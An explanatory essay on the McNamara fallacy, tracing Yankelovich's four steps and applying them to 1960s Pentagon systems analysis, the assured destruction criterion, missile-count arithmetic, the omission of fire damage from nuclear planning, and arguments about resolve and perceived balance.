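# The McNamara Fallacy and the Limits of Quantified Defense Requirements

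## What is the McNamara fallacy, and what was McNamara's method?

The McNamara fallacy is the error of basing decisions on what is easy to measure and treating what is hard to measure as unimportant or nonexistent. It is named after Robert McNamara, a former president of the Ford Motor Company who served as US Secretary of Defense from January 1961 to February 1968 and hired economists to quantify military choices. Daniel Yankelovich, an American pollster and market researcher, coined the term in 1971. It is best known as a criticism of the Pentagon's use of enemy deaths to measure progress in the Vietnam War. Doctors have since used it to criticize cancer trials that record how long a tumor stays under control but ignore the patient's quality of life. People now have the same concern about rules for artificial intelligence that depend on one quantity, such as the amount of computation used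 to train a model.

### Yankelovich's four steps

Yankelovich described a progression of four steps. First, people measure whatever is easy to measure, which he considered acceptable as far as it goes. Second, they disregard what they cannot easily measure, or give it an arbitrary number, which he called "artificial and misleading". Third, they presume that it is not very important ("blindness"). Fourth, they say that it does not exist ("suicide").

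The important change happens between the second and third steps. An analyst who leaves morale out of a table for lack of time has taken the second step, but still knows about the gap and can warn the table's readers. By the third step, the analyst believes the gap doesn't matter and sees no reason to warn them.

Yankelovich described the fallacy in "The New Odds", a speech he gave on October 15, 1971 to a marketing conference of the Sales Executives Club of New York. He told marketers not to trust their metrics too far. He also said that business and government had "justly celebrated" the strengths of McNamara's method, so he was not attacking measurement as such.

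The four steps more likely date from 1971 than from 1972, the year many people give. The magazine *Sales Management* carried an article by Yankelovich on November 15, 1971, and *Role Conflict* (Nason and Armstrong, 1972) cites the *Wall Street Journal* of November 24, 1971 for a speech he gave to the same club. Stavrow's *The McNamara Fallacy* credits the steps to Yankelovich's 1972 work "Corporate Priorities", and MetaFilter's *The McNamara Fallacy* (2018) also gives 1972.

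Why Yankelovich singled out McNamara is less clear. Popular accounts say he was explaining the American defeat in Vietnam, but in October 1971 the war was still more than three years from ending. A comment on Sketchplanations, an illustrated newsletter, says that the November article traces the name to Yankelovich's work with Ford while McNamara was there. The comment is weak evidence, though its explanation fits the audience.

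The historian David Hackett Fischer had already described the idea in *Historians' Fallacies* (1970). He called it the "quantitative fallacy", the belief that facts matter in proportion to how easily they can be counted. Fischer was writing about how historians choose their evidence, while Yankelovich was writing about managers, who act on the numbers and face the consequences.

### The economics of defense

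McNamara had made his reputation with statistics in the wartime Army Air Forces. The method he brought to the Pentagon came mostly from the RAND Corporation, a research organization set up by the Air Force. *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age*, by the RAND economists Hitch and McKean (1960), treated defense as a problem of scarce resources: how much the nation has, what share should go to security, and how efficiently the military uses that share. McNamara made Charles Hitch the Pentagon's comptroller.

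In *Evaluating Alternative Expenditure Programs* (1961), Roland McKean described two bad habits in setting a budget. Some people name a sum and refuse to exceed it, whatever the extra money would buy. Others list what the services "really need" and then look for the funds. McKean argued that nobody can judge whether a program is worth funding without knowing both what it costs and what it buys. He thought a government should keep adding to a program only as long as the last addition is worth more than anything else the money could buy.

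The Pentagon of the 1950s could hardly have followed this advice. *Defense Planning and Organization* (Enthoven and Rowen, 1961) compared each service to a college student living on his father's money, who asks for law books one day and a car the next instead of dividing a fixed income among competing wants. What he gets depends on what he asks for. Alain Enthoven, who had joined RAND in 1956, went on to run McNamara's Systems Analysis office. *Oral History Transcript* (Enthoven, 1968) dates his confirmation as assistant secretary for that work to July 1965. In an interview years later, Enthoven recalled the older arrangement as two separate worlds in which the Joint Chiefs of Staff dealt with strategy and requirements, the comptroller dealt with dollars, and neither dealt with the other's subject.

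The budget's categories also made it hard to see what each military mission cost. The Air Force's budget request for fiscal year 1958 included $3,840 million for "military personnel". That line covered the crews of nuclear bombers, the crews of tactical aircraft and everybody else in uniform, so an official could not use it to find the cost of a larger nuclear force. McKean proposed grouping spending by purpose: deterring or fighting all-out war, deterring or fighting limited wars, and research. The Air Force's B-52 bomber and the Navy's submarine-launched Polaris missile would both appear under the first heading, which would lead someone to ask which was the better buy. Hitch introduced a version of this approach, called program budgeting, in 1961. He first used it for the fiscal 1963 budget and had it project forces and costs five years ahead.

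McNamara gave that question to the Systems Analysis office. In the 1960s Pentagon, systems analysis meant comparing whole forces and programs using explicit and mostly quantitative models. The office's economists objected to the common practice of comparing armies by counting divisions, which treated one Soviet division as equal to one American. Enthoven recalled that the Soviet army supposedly got 175 divisions out of about two million men, while the US Army got 16 out of about one million. An American division with its supporting units took 30,000 men in peacetime, and a Soviet one took less than half that. His analysts told the planners to count men, guns and tanks instead, and by that count NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact had roughly equal numbers of soldiers in central Europe. Enthoven had an interest in defending his office's work, but counting divisions does look absurd on these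 figures.

### Choosing the criterion

The office's main tool was cost-effectiveness analysis, which compares options by the cost of reaching a stated level of a measured result. *Cost-Effectiveness*, an introduction by another RAND analyst, E. S. Quade (1965), divides any such analysis into five parts: an objective, alternative ways to reach it, the cost of each, a model that predicts what each alternative will cost and achieve, and a criterion for ranking the alternatives. Quade took a broad view of cost. He said that a study of how to eliminate guerrillas should count harm to bystanders as a cost, because it may recruit more guerrillas.

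An analysis with correct figures can still mislead if it uses the wrong criterion. The Air & Space Forces Association's *Cost/Effectiveness* (1963), an article in a magazine sympathetic to the Air Force, gives an example from the Second World War. Statisticians noticed that a convoy crossing the Atlantic lost about the same number of ships whatever its size, so a bigger convoy would lose a smaller percentage. But big convoys waited for ships to assemble, sailed at the speed of the slowest ship and jammed the ports when they arrived. By the magazine's account, less cargo got across each month. The proper measure was cargo delivered in a given time rather than the share of ships that survived. The magazine gives no figures, so the example is more useful as an illustration than as historical evidence.

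For nuclear forces, McNamara's criterion was "combat effectiveness per dollar of outlay". He told Congress that this part of defense allowed "reasonably precise calculation". Planners listed the targets, worked out how many weapons of what size would destroy them, and compared ways of delivering those weapons by the number and weight of warheads, their accuracy, and their chance of getting through enemy defenses. Since the enemy might strike first, planners also estimated how much of each force would survive.

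That last estimate matters because the force was meant to deter an enemy from attacking, by making its likely losses greater than anything it could gain. A nuclear force that an enemy can destroy on the ground deters poorly, however large it is, and may even invite attack. McKean noted that new weapons which help a country strike first, without helping it strike back, could produce "negative deterrence". Planners therefore counted what would be left after an enemy's first strike. Even that count is an indirect measure, because deterrence, as Quade put it, exists only in the enemy's mind. Analysts used expected deaths or square feet of roof destroyed as substitutes. A force that could kill 50 percent more people would not necessarily deter 50 percent more, and Quade mentioned arguments that in some circumstances the most destructive system might deter least.

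### A worked example

The figures below are illustrative and describe no real weapon. A missile costs $10 million over its life and carries one warhead. A bomber costs $32 million and carries four, but it sits on an open airfield, so fewer bombers survive a surprise attack. The criterion is:

cost per surviving warhead = cost of weapon ÷ (warheads carried × share surviving)

| | Missile | Bomber |
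|---|---|---|
| Cost of one weapon | $10 million | $32 million |
| Warheads carried | 1 | 4 |
| Share surviving a first strike | 80% | 40% |
| Cost per warhead bought | $10 million | $8 million |
| Cost per surviving warhead | $12.5 million | $20 million |
| Surviving warheads for $1 billion | 80 | 50 |

A planner who counts warheads bought will choose the bomber, but counting the warheads that survive favors the missile. The second criterion is closer to the purpose. The Air & Space Forces Association article argued that Polaris would not exist if cost-effectiveness were the only consideration, since it cost so much more than Minuteman, the Air Force's land-based missile. That is true of cost per warhead bought, but if surviving warheads are counted, a submarine's ability to hide is part of its effectiveness.

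The table leaves out that a bomber crew can take off on a warning and turn back if the warning proves false, while nobody can recall a ballistic missile. The formula has no term for this difference, so the bomber would still score $20 million if its crew couldn't turn back and nothing else changed.

The calculation is useful because it puts a price on the omitted quality. Fifty surviving warheads cost $625 million as missiles and $1 billion as bombers. If the only other difference is that bombers can be recalled, the decision-maker can judge whether recall is worth the extra $375 million. Choosing missiles after deciding that it isn't does not commit the McNamara fallacy, but choosing them from the bottom row of the table without considering recall does.

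The ability to recall bombers might also affect the calculation through their survival rate. Because crews can turn back, a commander can launch bombers on a doubtful warning, and bombers in the air are hard to destroy. If this raised their survival rate from 40 to 80 percent, the cost per surviving warhead would fall to $10 million, making the bomber the cheaper option. An analyst might think of this from knowing how air bases work, but not from the table alone. In either case, the formula omits the value of not starting a nuclear war by mistake.

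The actual dispute over bombers was similar. The magazine complained that McNamara's Pentagon treated destroying targets as the whole job, when an air campaign also needs flexibility and reconnaissance to find targets that move. The Air Force had a stake in bombers, and Enthoven charged that some people fought for a favorite weapon "because it symbolizes a way of life". But the complaint could still be right, because a service with a stake in a weapon is also likely to know what the weapon does that the formula leaves out. Quade thought bargaining among the services was partly useful because rivals raise considerations that analysts have missed.

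Quade's paper makes it hard to equate McNamara's method with the fallacy. Six years before Yankelovich's speech, Quade warned that flexibility, prestige abroad and effects on domestic politics had no measure, and might deserve as much weight as any calculated outcome of a war. He worried that people would be "mesmerized" by the precision of the numbers and neglect the rest, and advised the person responsible for the decision to weigh those things personally. The paper shows how a careful analyst thought the work should be done, but it is not evidence of how McNamara's staff handled any particular decision.

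### Four ways a number can mislead

People now use "McNamara fallacy" to describe almost any problem with a metric. The term covers at least four different faults, and each needs a different remedy.

A measure can leave out a factor even when every figure in the calculation is correct. Cost per surviving warhead, for example, does not account for whether a weapon can be recalled after launch. Analysts can fix this by including the factor or by telling the decision-maker that it is missing.

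A number may be a weak proxy, which means it stands in for something harder to measure but tracks it poorly. The share of ships that survived was a weak proxy for how well Britain was supplied, as was the number of divisions for an army's strength. In such cases the analyst needs a better measure, because adding other considerations to a bad one will not help much.

People may also game a number, changing what they do or report because something depends on it. Enthoven and Rowen saw this among the military services, whose rivalry encouraged them to understate what a weapon would cost and overstate how well it would perform. They still thought the rivalry was worth having because a critic with a selfish motive would at least be persistent. The remedy is to change the incentives or have someone with nothing to gain make the estimate.

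The data may also be wrong even when no one has a bad motive. Quade reported one analyst's estimate that a first-rate forecaster working before the Second World War, using the methods of 1965, would have predicted only a quarter to a third of the Soviet Union's actual total loss of life. Only better data and checks on the data can correct such errors.

The fallacy Yankelovich described is one of omission. His third and fourth steps describe people who forget that they left something out. The second step also touches on weak proxies and false data, since an arbitrary number for an unmeasured quality is partly each. His account doesn't require anyone to react to the measurement, so a planner could commit the fallacy with a number that no one else ever saw.

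Gaming falls under Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people's rewards or limits depend on it. The British economist Charles Goodhart first observed this in 1975 in monetary policy, where statistical patterns tended to break down when the authorities tried to use them for control. A weak proxy is not itself a case of Goodhart's law, but it allows gaming, because people can raise the number without doing more of what it stands for. False data is a case of Goodhart's law when incentives cause it, as when an officer inflates a report because his promotion depends on it, but not when it comes from an honest miscount. Critics have alleged all four faults in the Vietnam body count, and proving one does not settle whether the others were present.

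### Floor, ceiling and trigger

How much harm a misleading number does depends on whether it is used as a floor (the minimum needed), a ceiling (the maximum allowed), or a trigger (the point at which duties begin).

The first two are built into cost-effectiveness analysis. Quade gave it two standard forms: minimize cost while meeting some mission requirement, or maximize a physical measure of output within a fixed budget. With *C* for cost and *E* for measured effectiveness, the forms are:

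- minimize *C*, subject to *E* ≥ the required level (a floor under effectiveness)
- maximize *E*, subject to *C* ≤ the budget (a ceiling on cost)

The most famous minimum requirement of McNamara's years was assured destruction, the ability to destroy a stated share of an attacker's population and industry after absorbing its first strike. If a minimum requirement omits something a country needs, the country can meet the requirement and still lack it. Suppliers are also tempted to argue for a higher minimum, which is a long-standing problem with letting the military services state their own "needs".

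A ceiling fails in the opposite direction, when the measured quantity stays under the limit but the thing that worried people grows in a form the limit does not count. For instance, a cap on the number of missiles gives both sides a reason to put more warheads on each missile. Ceilings are especially vulnerable to Goodhart's law because anyone who wants more of the limited thing will look for a form that isn't counted.

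A rough proxy can work well as a trigger for closer review even when it would be a poor floor or ceiling. Tax authorities in many countries, for example, require a return from anyone whose income passes a set amount. The amount only determines whose affairs are reviewed, not who is cheating or what anyone owes. If it catches people who owe nothing, they just have some paperwork to do. This approach works provided that someone does the review and the worst cases do not fall just below the threshold.

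## How did the Pentagon turn nuclear deterrence into a number?

By 1968 the Pentagon was using two percentages to define how much nuclear force was enough. Under its assured destruction criterion, American forces had to be able to absorb a Soviet first strike and then kill 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and destroy 50 percent of Soviet industry. Many people know this criterion as MAD, for "mutual assured destruction", a name the strategist Donald Brennan gave it in 1969 because he thought the idea was mad.

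McNamara chose the percentages. *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), by Enthoven and his Systems Analysis colleague K. Wayne Smith, called them a "judgment reached by the Secretary of Defense" that the president, Congress and apparently the public accepted. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* quotes this passage. McNamara himself told Congress in January 1968 that he "would judge" that the ability to destroy a fifth to a fourth of the Soviet population would be an effective deterrent. *An Analysis of "Assured Destruction"* (Boylan, Brennan and Kahn, 1972) reprinted McNamara's statement to dispute it.

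The percentages had changed several times before then. In November 1963 McNamara's test was the destruction of 150 cities, 30 percent of the population, half of industry, and the Soviet government and military controls. A few weeks later the budget director, Kermit Gordon, used the same test in his *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9* to question whether the country needed more than 950 Minuteman missiles. In December 1964 McNamara sent President Johnson the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, which lowered the population figure to 25 percent and raised the industrial one to more than two-thirds. He wrote that the question of how much destruction was needed "cannot be answered precisely" and offered these figures as a reasonable assumption. A year later, in the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic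 Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965), he wrote that the government "cannot and need not state with precision" what damage would deter.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff had described the goal as being able to destroy the Soviet Union and its European satellites "as national societies", a phrase too vague to translate into a number of missiles. Once the goal was expressed as percentages of damage, analysts could calculate how many warheads it required, and then how many missiles were needed to deliver them.

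### What each extra warhead would destroy

According to Enthoven and Smith's table, 100 one-megaton warheads delivered on the Soviet Union would kill about 37 million people, or 15 percent of the population, and destroy 59 percent of industry. Delivering 200 would kill 21 percent of the population and destroy 72 percent of industry, which meets the criterion. McNamara's 1964 memorandum has an earlier, longer version of the table, which assumes a population of 240 million with few fallout shelters.

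| One-megaton warheads delivered | Soviet dead | Share of population | Share of industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 million | 11% | 50% |
| 200 | 46 million | 19% | 65% |
| 400 | 68 million | 28% | 74% |
| 800 | 94 million | 39% | 77% |
| 1,200 | 109 million | 45% | 79% |
| 1,600 | 118 million | 49% | 80% |

The number of deaths added by each extra warhead falls quickly, because the largest cities are targeted first. Each extra warhead adds an average of 210,000 deaths between 100 and 200 warheads, 65,000 between 400 and 800, and only 22,500 between 1,200 and 1,600. The 100 largest Soviet cities held 24 percent of the population and 64 percent of industry, but beyond about 850 warheads the remaining targets were towns of fewer than 20,000 people.

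The table also shows that the industrial half of the criterion had no effect on the size of the force, because the first 100 warheads would already destroy half of Soviet industry. The number of warheads needed therefore depended on the population figure, which is close to the 27 percent of Soviet citizens who lived in the 150 largest cities. McNamara seems to have looked for the point where the curve flattened and judged that this much destruction would deter. But the curve flattened because of where Soviet citizens lived, so it shows only where more warheads would add little damage. Whether the damage up to that point would deter anyone depended on what Soviet leaders valued.

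Even the measured part of the table depended on definitions. Until 1965, the analysts measured industry with an index that gave extra weight to war-supporting plants. Those plants stood close together, so a few warheads would destroy a large share of them. When they switched to gross industrial product alone, estimated industrial damage fell at every level of attack, even though the weapons and factories were the same.

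### Equivalent megatons

The 1964 table could treat warheads and megatons as the same thing because the warheads it assumed each had a yield of about one megaton. To add up weapons of different sizes, analysts used the equivalent megaton, a unit that adjusts a weapon's explosive yield for the area it can destroy. For *N* warheads of *Y* megatons each:

equivalent megatons = *N* × *Y*^(2/3)

The exponent comes from how blast spreads. The distance at which an explosion produces a given air pressure grows with the cube root of its yield, and the area inside that distance grows with the square of the distance. A bomb with eight times the yield therefore reaches twice as far and destroys four times the area, so an eight-megaton warhead counts as four equivalent megatons. Many small warheads also do more damage than one large warhead with the same total yield. Eight 125-kiloton warheads, for example,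 total one megaton but count as two equivalent megatons.

Time's contemporary article *Defense* gave a rougher version of this rule, reporting that two well-placed 10-megaton warheads could do almost as much damage as one of 100 megatons. The formula gives 9.3 equivalent megatons for the pair and 21.5 for the single bomb, so the claim holds only if much of the larger bomb's blast would fall on open country. The unit is also a poor guide to attacks on hardened targets such as missile silos, where accuracy matters more than yield. By the magazine's figures, a 20 percent gain in accuracy helps as much as doubling the explosive force.

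### From delivered warheads to deployed missiles

A missile has to get through four stages before its warhead counts as delivered. McNamara defined them in the 1964 memorandum. The alert rate is the share of missiles ready to fire at once. The survival rate is the share of those that come through the enemy's first strike in working order. Reliability is the chance that a missile launches, flies to its target and detonates, and penetration is the chance that it gets past enemy defenses. This gives:

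missiles deployed = warheads delivered ÷ (alert × survival × reliability × penetration)

The next table shows how many missiles it takes to deliver 400 warheads if each missile carries one warhead and every missile is on alert. The rates are illustrative.

| Survival | Reliability | Penetration | Share delivered | Missiles to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 73% | 549 |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 51% | 782 |
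| 60% | 80% | 80% | 38% | 1,042 |
| 40% | 80% | 80% | 26% | 1,563 |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 22% | 1,852 |

Because the rates multiply, halving any one of them doubles the number of missiles required. Moderately lowering all three has an even larger effect. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser at the time, recalled that Air Force requests for Minuteman missiles ranged from 2,400 to 10,000 (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Assured Destruction*, 2011). An analyst who set all three rates at 55 percent would get about 2,400 without changing the criterion.

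Some of the rates are much easier to estimate than others. Engineers can estimate a missile's reliability by test-firing it, but survival and penetration rates depend on what the Soviet Union builds and how it chooses to attack. McNamara thought this kind of uncertainty was perhaps the most pervasive.

His analysts' estimates for real weapons showed similar swings. They estimated that 540 Minuteman missiles, at a five-year cost of $2.6 billion, could attack the 150 largest Soviet cities on their own. If the Soviets defended 15 cities against missiles and aimed 300 of their own missiles at Minuteman, the same task would require 950 missiles and cost $4.5 billion. Soviet defenses could also change which weapon was cheapest. Against existing defenses, it was the B-52 bomber with a new short-range missile, at $1.8 billion. Better Soviet air defenses would raise that cost to $5.4 billion, more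 than Minuteman's.

In 1965 the analysts estimated the cost of insuring against missiles that worked less well than expected, starting with a force just large enough for assured destruction. If the missiles were 80 percent as effective as planned, making up the difference with more missiles would cost $0.8 billion. At 60 percent it would cost $2 billion, at 40 percent $4.5 billion and at 20 percent $12 billion. Apart from rounding, these figures fit the formula $3 billion × (1 ÷ effectiveness − 1). The cost climbs steeply at low effectiveness because the formula divides by a small number. Below about half the expected effectiveness, the existing type of B-52 was cheaper insurance than more missiles.

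The most sensitive comparison is in the 1966 *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*. A thousand pounds of missile payload cost $4.5 million over ten years on Minuteman and $14.2 million on Polaris. For reliable payload that survived a light Soviet attack, the cost was $6.9 million on Minuteman and $31.8 million on Polaris. After a heavy attack, the Minuteman cost rose to $62 million, but the Polaris cost stayed at $31.8 million because the missiles were hidden at sea. Government censors removed the share of land-based missiles that each attack destroyed, but the cost ratios imply about 10 percent for the light attack and 90 percent for the heavy one.

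People outside the Pentagon could get almost any answer from the same arithmetic. Seymour Melman, a Columbia University professor, calculated that American forces could destroy the 140 largest Soviet cities 78 times over. Katz (1964), in *The Myth of Overkill*, replied with harsher assumptions. If a surprise attack hit 90 percent of the force, 30 percent of the rest worked, and Soviet defenses stopped 70 percent of those, about 1 percent of the original force would arrive. That would reduce Melman's 78 to about two. Amrom Katz worked at RAND, was writing in a magazine favored by the Air Force, and had chosen his rates to make a point. But he was right that Melman's result depended on assumptions Melman had not justified.

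### A floor used as a ceiling

Assured destruction formally set a minimum for nuclear forces, but William Kaufmann, one of McNamara's top aides, said its main purpose was to limit them.

In June 1962 McNamara had announced a different strategy, under which the United States would aim first at Soviet military forces and try to spare cities. That strategy set no limit on the American force, because every new Soviet missile was another target. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, responded by asking for about 10,000 Minuteman missiles. McNamara kept asking Kaufmann, "What's the ceiling on this thing?" The staff answered that bombers, land-based missiles and submarine missiles should each have enough warheads to deliver 400 megatons. "It was a device to try to fend off the Air Force, primarily," Kaufmann said in a 1996 interview quoted in Air & Space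 Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* (2001). He also called assured destruction "a white lie".

Evidence from the time fits Kaufmann's account, though he was recalling events from more than thirty years before and the magazine was unsympathetic to McNamara. In an August 1963 paper, the Pentagon used assured destruction to justify 1,200 Minuteman missiles. An official who sent a colleague a critique of the paper expected Enthoven to change the rationale "without changing the figures", according to a document published by the Office of the Historian. The final number was 1,000. Bundy wrote that McNamara picked it because Congress would find it "acceptably large", and that McNamara could not himself show it was strategically necessary.

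The criterion would have allowed a much smaller force. McNamara told Johnson in 1964 that the missiles already authorized could survive a Soviet first strike and still kill 105 million people, about 44 percent of the Soviet population, without bombers. In his 1967 *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*, he said that the forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons. He later conceded that American superiority was "more than we require" and blamed poor information about Soviet plans.

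The criterion had some success as a ceiling. The military services proposed spending $50.5 billion on strategic forces for fiscal years 1967 to 1971, and McNamara recommended $27.3 billion. He also held Minuteman at 1,000 missiles, but the limit did not cover warheads. A State Department analysis from December 1966, held by the National Security Archive, projected that the missile force would grow from 1,400 warheads to more than 4,000 by 1972 with no increase in launchers, because new missiles would carry several warheads each.

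By the magazine's account, the staff chose the percentages without rigorous analysis, and the precise calculations that followed made those percentages look better founded than they were. Kaufmann's "white lie" may refer to that misleading impression rather than to false damage estimates.

### The number and the war plan

The criterion guided what the Pentagon bought, but its commanders planned to hit different targets. "We never targeted cities," General Russell Dougherty, a former head of the Strategic Air Command, told the magazine. The first combined nuclear war plan, SIOP-62, covered military bases, government control centers and urban-industrial targets in the Soviet Union, China and allied countries, according to *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (Burr, 2004). Dougherty's claim is therefore true only in a narrow sense. Planners may not have chosen aim points to kill civilians,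 but factories and ministries are in cities, and the attack would have killed tens of millions of people.

The war plan did not start from a required amount of damage. According to *Thinking About America's Defense* (Kent, 2008), the Navy and Army were objecting in 1960 to the draft plan that the Air Force favored. They said that fewer bombers would get through than the Air Force expected, and that it was overestimating how hard Soviet factories were to destroy. Glenn Kent, then an Air Force colonel, thought these arguments could never end because nobody had fought an all-out nuclear war. To get around them, he came up with the idea of presenting the plan purely as a list of which weapon went to which aim point, with "not a hint" of any objective it had to meet.

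At a meeting in Omaha that December, General Thomas Power told Secretary of Defense Thomas Gates that the services disagreed about the likely effects, but that he had accepted every change they wanted to the target list. Gates pushed the plan through, and the Joint Chiefs approved it the next morning. The planners in Omaha had decided where to send a fixed number of weapons. A few years later, Systems Analysis started from a set amount of damage and calculated how many weapons to buy, but neither group had to reconcile its answer with the other's.

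McNamara acknowledged this difference to Johnson. He wrote in 1964 that firing the whole force at cities would be a poor use of it, because the added destruction fell off after about 400 warheads, and that the rest could be more useful for destroying Soviet weapons before they were launched at America. Assured destruction measured what the force could do if a president ordered an attack, not whether the Soviets believed a president would order one.

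### The fire that planners left out

All these calculations depend on how much damage one warhead does. In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), Lynn Eden, a historian of nuclear weapons at Stanford University, found that American war planners had counted only blast and ignored the fires that a nuclear explosion would start. She argued that for modern weapons the fires would often, and predictably, do much more damage than the blast. In a related article, *City on Fire* (2004), she concluded that ignoring fire had let planners demand a far larger arsenal than they needed.

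Eden's main example is a 300-kiloton weapon exploding 1,500 feet above the Pentagon. The blast would crush the Pentagon and knock down buildings nearby. The heat would start fires over a much wider area, and within tens of minutes they would merge into a mass fire covering 40 to 65 square miles, a radius of roughly 3.5 to 4.6 miles. Her "very conservative estimate" is that counting fire would double the calculated damage from a modern nuclear weapon.

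Planners knew that nuclear weapons cause fires. Charles Hitch, later McNamara's comptroller, co-wrote a 1952 RAND study that advised expecting a firestorm as far as four miles from a five-megaton explosion. In 1960 Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, complained that SIOP-62 ignored firestorms that were "certain" to happen. President Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, made a similar complaint, and Gates's office warned that counting only blast might be inflating the number of weapons required. The planning staff in Omaha rejected this criticism in 1961, writing that firestorms "may or may not occur."

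Eden attributes the omission of fire damage to habit and organization. Air Force analysts had studied blast since the Second World War and developed a scoring system that predicted it well, but no comparable experts worked on fire. Before one nuclear test in 1953, technicians made a house fire-resistant so that they could measure the blast damage more clearly. In the 1980s the physicist Harold Brode and his colleagues developed a method for predicting fire damage and argued that it could be as reliable as the one for blast. But in the early 1990s Vice Admiral Michael Colley, the deputy director of the planning staff, who told Eden that "fire is gravy," canceled the research.

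Planners left fire out of their damage estimates, which amounts to estimating fire damage at zero, the kind of arbitrary number that Yankelovich called misleading. They had a reasonable defense, because a commander who must be sure of destroying a target should count only effects he can rely on. *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, still found "no basis for estimating" the probability of a mass fire. But zero is a bad estimate for deciding how many weapons to buy or predicting how many civilians an attack will kill.

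In a hostile 2005 review in *Physics Today*, Peter Zimmerman accused Eden of alleging a conspiracy in her book *Whole World on Fire*. He pointed out that nobody could calculate mass fires reliably until the 1980s, and said that blast had destroyed a far larger area than fire at Hiroshima. He also criticized her for using the example of a 100-kiloton bomb exploded at ground level, when planners would explode it in the air to increase the blast. Eden replied in *Book Review on Fire* (2005) that her example was a 300-kiloton bomb exploded at 1,500 feet, and that she had argued against the conspiracy explanation.

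Brode (2005), in *Book Review on Fire*, took her side, though he admitted having an interest in the matter because she had relied on his work. He doubted there had been a conspiracy and thought planners might have chosen differently had they studied fire as hard as blast. He conceded that a higher explosion might do blast damage over a larger area, which supports part of Zimmerman's criticism. Zimmerman's point about the missing calculations is also fair, but it explains the omission without showing that it was harmless. The size of the effect is less settled than the omission. *The Physical Consequences of Nuclear Weapons Use*, a later review of the evidence by Frankel, Scouras and Ullrich, still found very large uncertainties about the physical effects of nuclear weapons.

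Eden's evidence mostly concerns the Omaha planners. McNamara's 1964 table gives separate figures for a Soviet Union with and without a national fallout shelter program, but it has no column for fire. The equivalent megaton is also based on blast, because its two-thirds exponent matches how the area of blast damage grows with yield. Without haze or absorption by the air, the area a bomb heats to a given level grows in direct proportion to its yield, so the exponent understates the fire damage from large weapons.

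If McNamara's table left out fire, and fire doubles the area that each warhead destroys, fewer than 200 warheads would have met the criterion. It would still have taken more than 100, because fire adds little destruction in a small town that the blast already covers.

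## Can a count of warheads stand for resolve and perceptions?

McNamara's tables did not measure resolve, the willingness to accept losses and run risks for a goal. By the mid-1960s Soviet missiles could destroy American cities in retaliation for an attack, so a Soviet leader could have accepted every figure in the tables and still doubted that any American president would sacrifice Chicago to defend West Berlin.

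### A threat too costly to carry out

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the best-known account of how such a threat could work. *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) begins with an ordinary bargaining problem. A threat does little if the other side knows that the person making it would rather not carry it out when the time comes. One remedy is commitment, which means giving up the freedom to back down. *Arms and Influence* (1966) uses the example of the American garrison in West Berlin. An analyst who scored the garrison by its firepower would have rated it close to zero, since a few thousand soldiers could not have held the city against the Soviet army. But a Soviet attack would have killed them, and no president could easily have let that pass.

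A garrison cannot commit a president to a war that would destroy the country. Schelling answered that a leader can instead start or prolong a crisis that might escalate to nuclear war through an accident, a false alarm or a local commander's mistake, without threatening to start one deliberately. He compared this to standing on a slope that gets steeper toward a cliff, where nobody knows exactly where a climber will slip. Each side edges downward until one finds the risk too great and gives way. Schelling called this a "competition in risk taking", which the side that cares more can win even if the other has more weapons.

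A small model, much simpler than Schelling's own, shows where weapons enter the contest. Suppose a leader values winning a crisis at *V* and expects a nuclear war to cost *D*. If the leader stands firm, there is a probability *p* of war, and otherwise the other side gives way. Standing firm is then better than backing down when:

*p* < *V* ÷ (*V* + *D*)

With *V* at 1 and *D* at 99, the leader will accept a risk of up to 1 percent. Halving the damage or doubling the value of the prize raises that limit by the same amount, to about 2 percent. Under assured destruction, the United States sized its force by the damage it could do to the Soviet Union, which is the *D* in the Soviet leader's formula. Extra American warheads could lower the American *D* only by destroying Soviet weapons before launch. A count of warheads does not measure *V* for either side.

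In a 1970 report to Congress, President Nixon asked whether a president under nuclear attack should have only "the single option of ordering the mass destruction of enemy civilians", knowing that the mass slaughter of Americans would follow. James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, repeated the question in his annual report of March 1974, reproduced in the Air & Space Forces Association's *Schlesinger's Limited Nuclear Options* (2006). Schlesinger admitted that Americans found it hard to believe they would destroy Soviet cities in reply to a limited attack on military targets. An opponent might therefore be tempted to test whether they would.

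Nixon's "single option" was an exaggeration. According to the National Security Archive, the Kennedy administration had already divided the war plan into five major options. Schlesinger complained that most of the existing options were massive, and he wanted much smaller ones that bore some relation to the provocation. His critics replied that smaller options would make nuclear war easier to contemplate. Schlesinger wrote that the change did not require major new weapons or spending. He was trying to make the threat more believable, and he did not think buying more warheads was the way to do it.

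### What rivals and allies see

In the same report, Schlesinger demanded "essential equivalence" between American and Soviet forces. By then, several strategists were arguing that the visible balance of forces mattered in itself, regardless of what either side could do in a war.

Paul Nitze, who worked for McNamara in the early 1960s, had held a version of this view for two decades. In a 1956 article he compared nuclear weapons to the queens in chess, which may never take a piece but still affect how boldly each player moves the pawns. According to *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, Nitze thought the United States had nuclear superiority until 1954 and again from 1956 to 1962, after which it chose to improve its technology rather than enlarge its forces.

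In 1976 Nitze wrote that he feared the Soviet Union might use part of its missile force to destroy most of the American land-based missiles and still have more left than the United States. An American president would then have to either give in or attack Soviet cities and lose American ones. Nitze thought the Soviet Union could benefit without launching this attack, because if both governments expected a war to go that way, the American one would be more cautious in every crisis. That depends on how Soviet leaders actually thought, which is a separate question. Nitze's alternative to assured destruction was also a calculation, which compared the missile payload each side would have left after an exchange.

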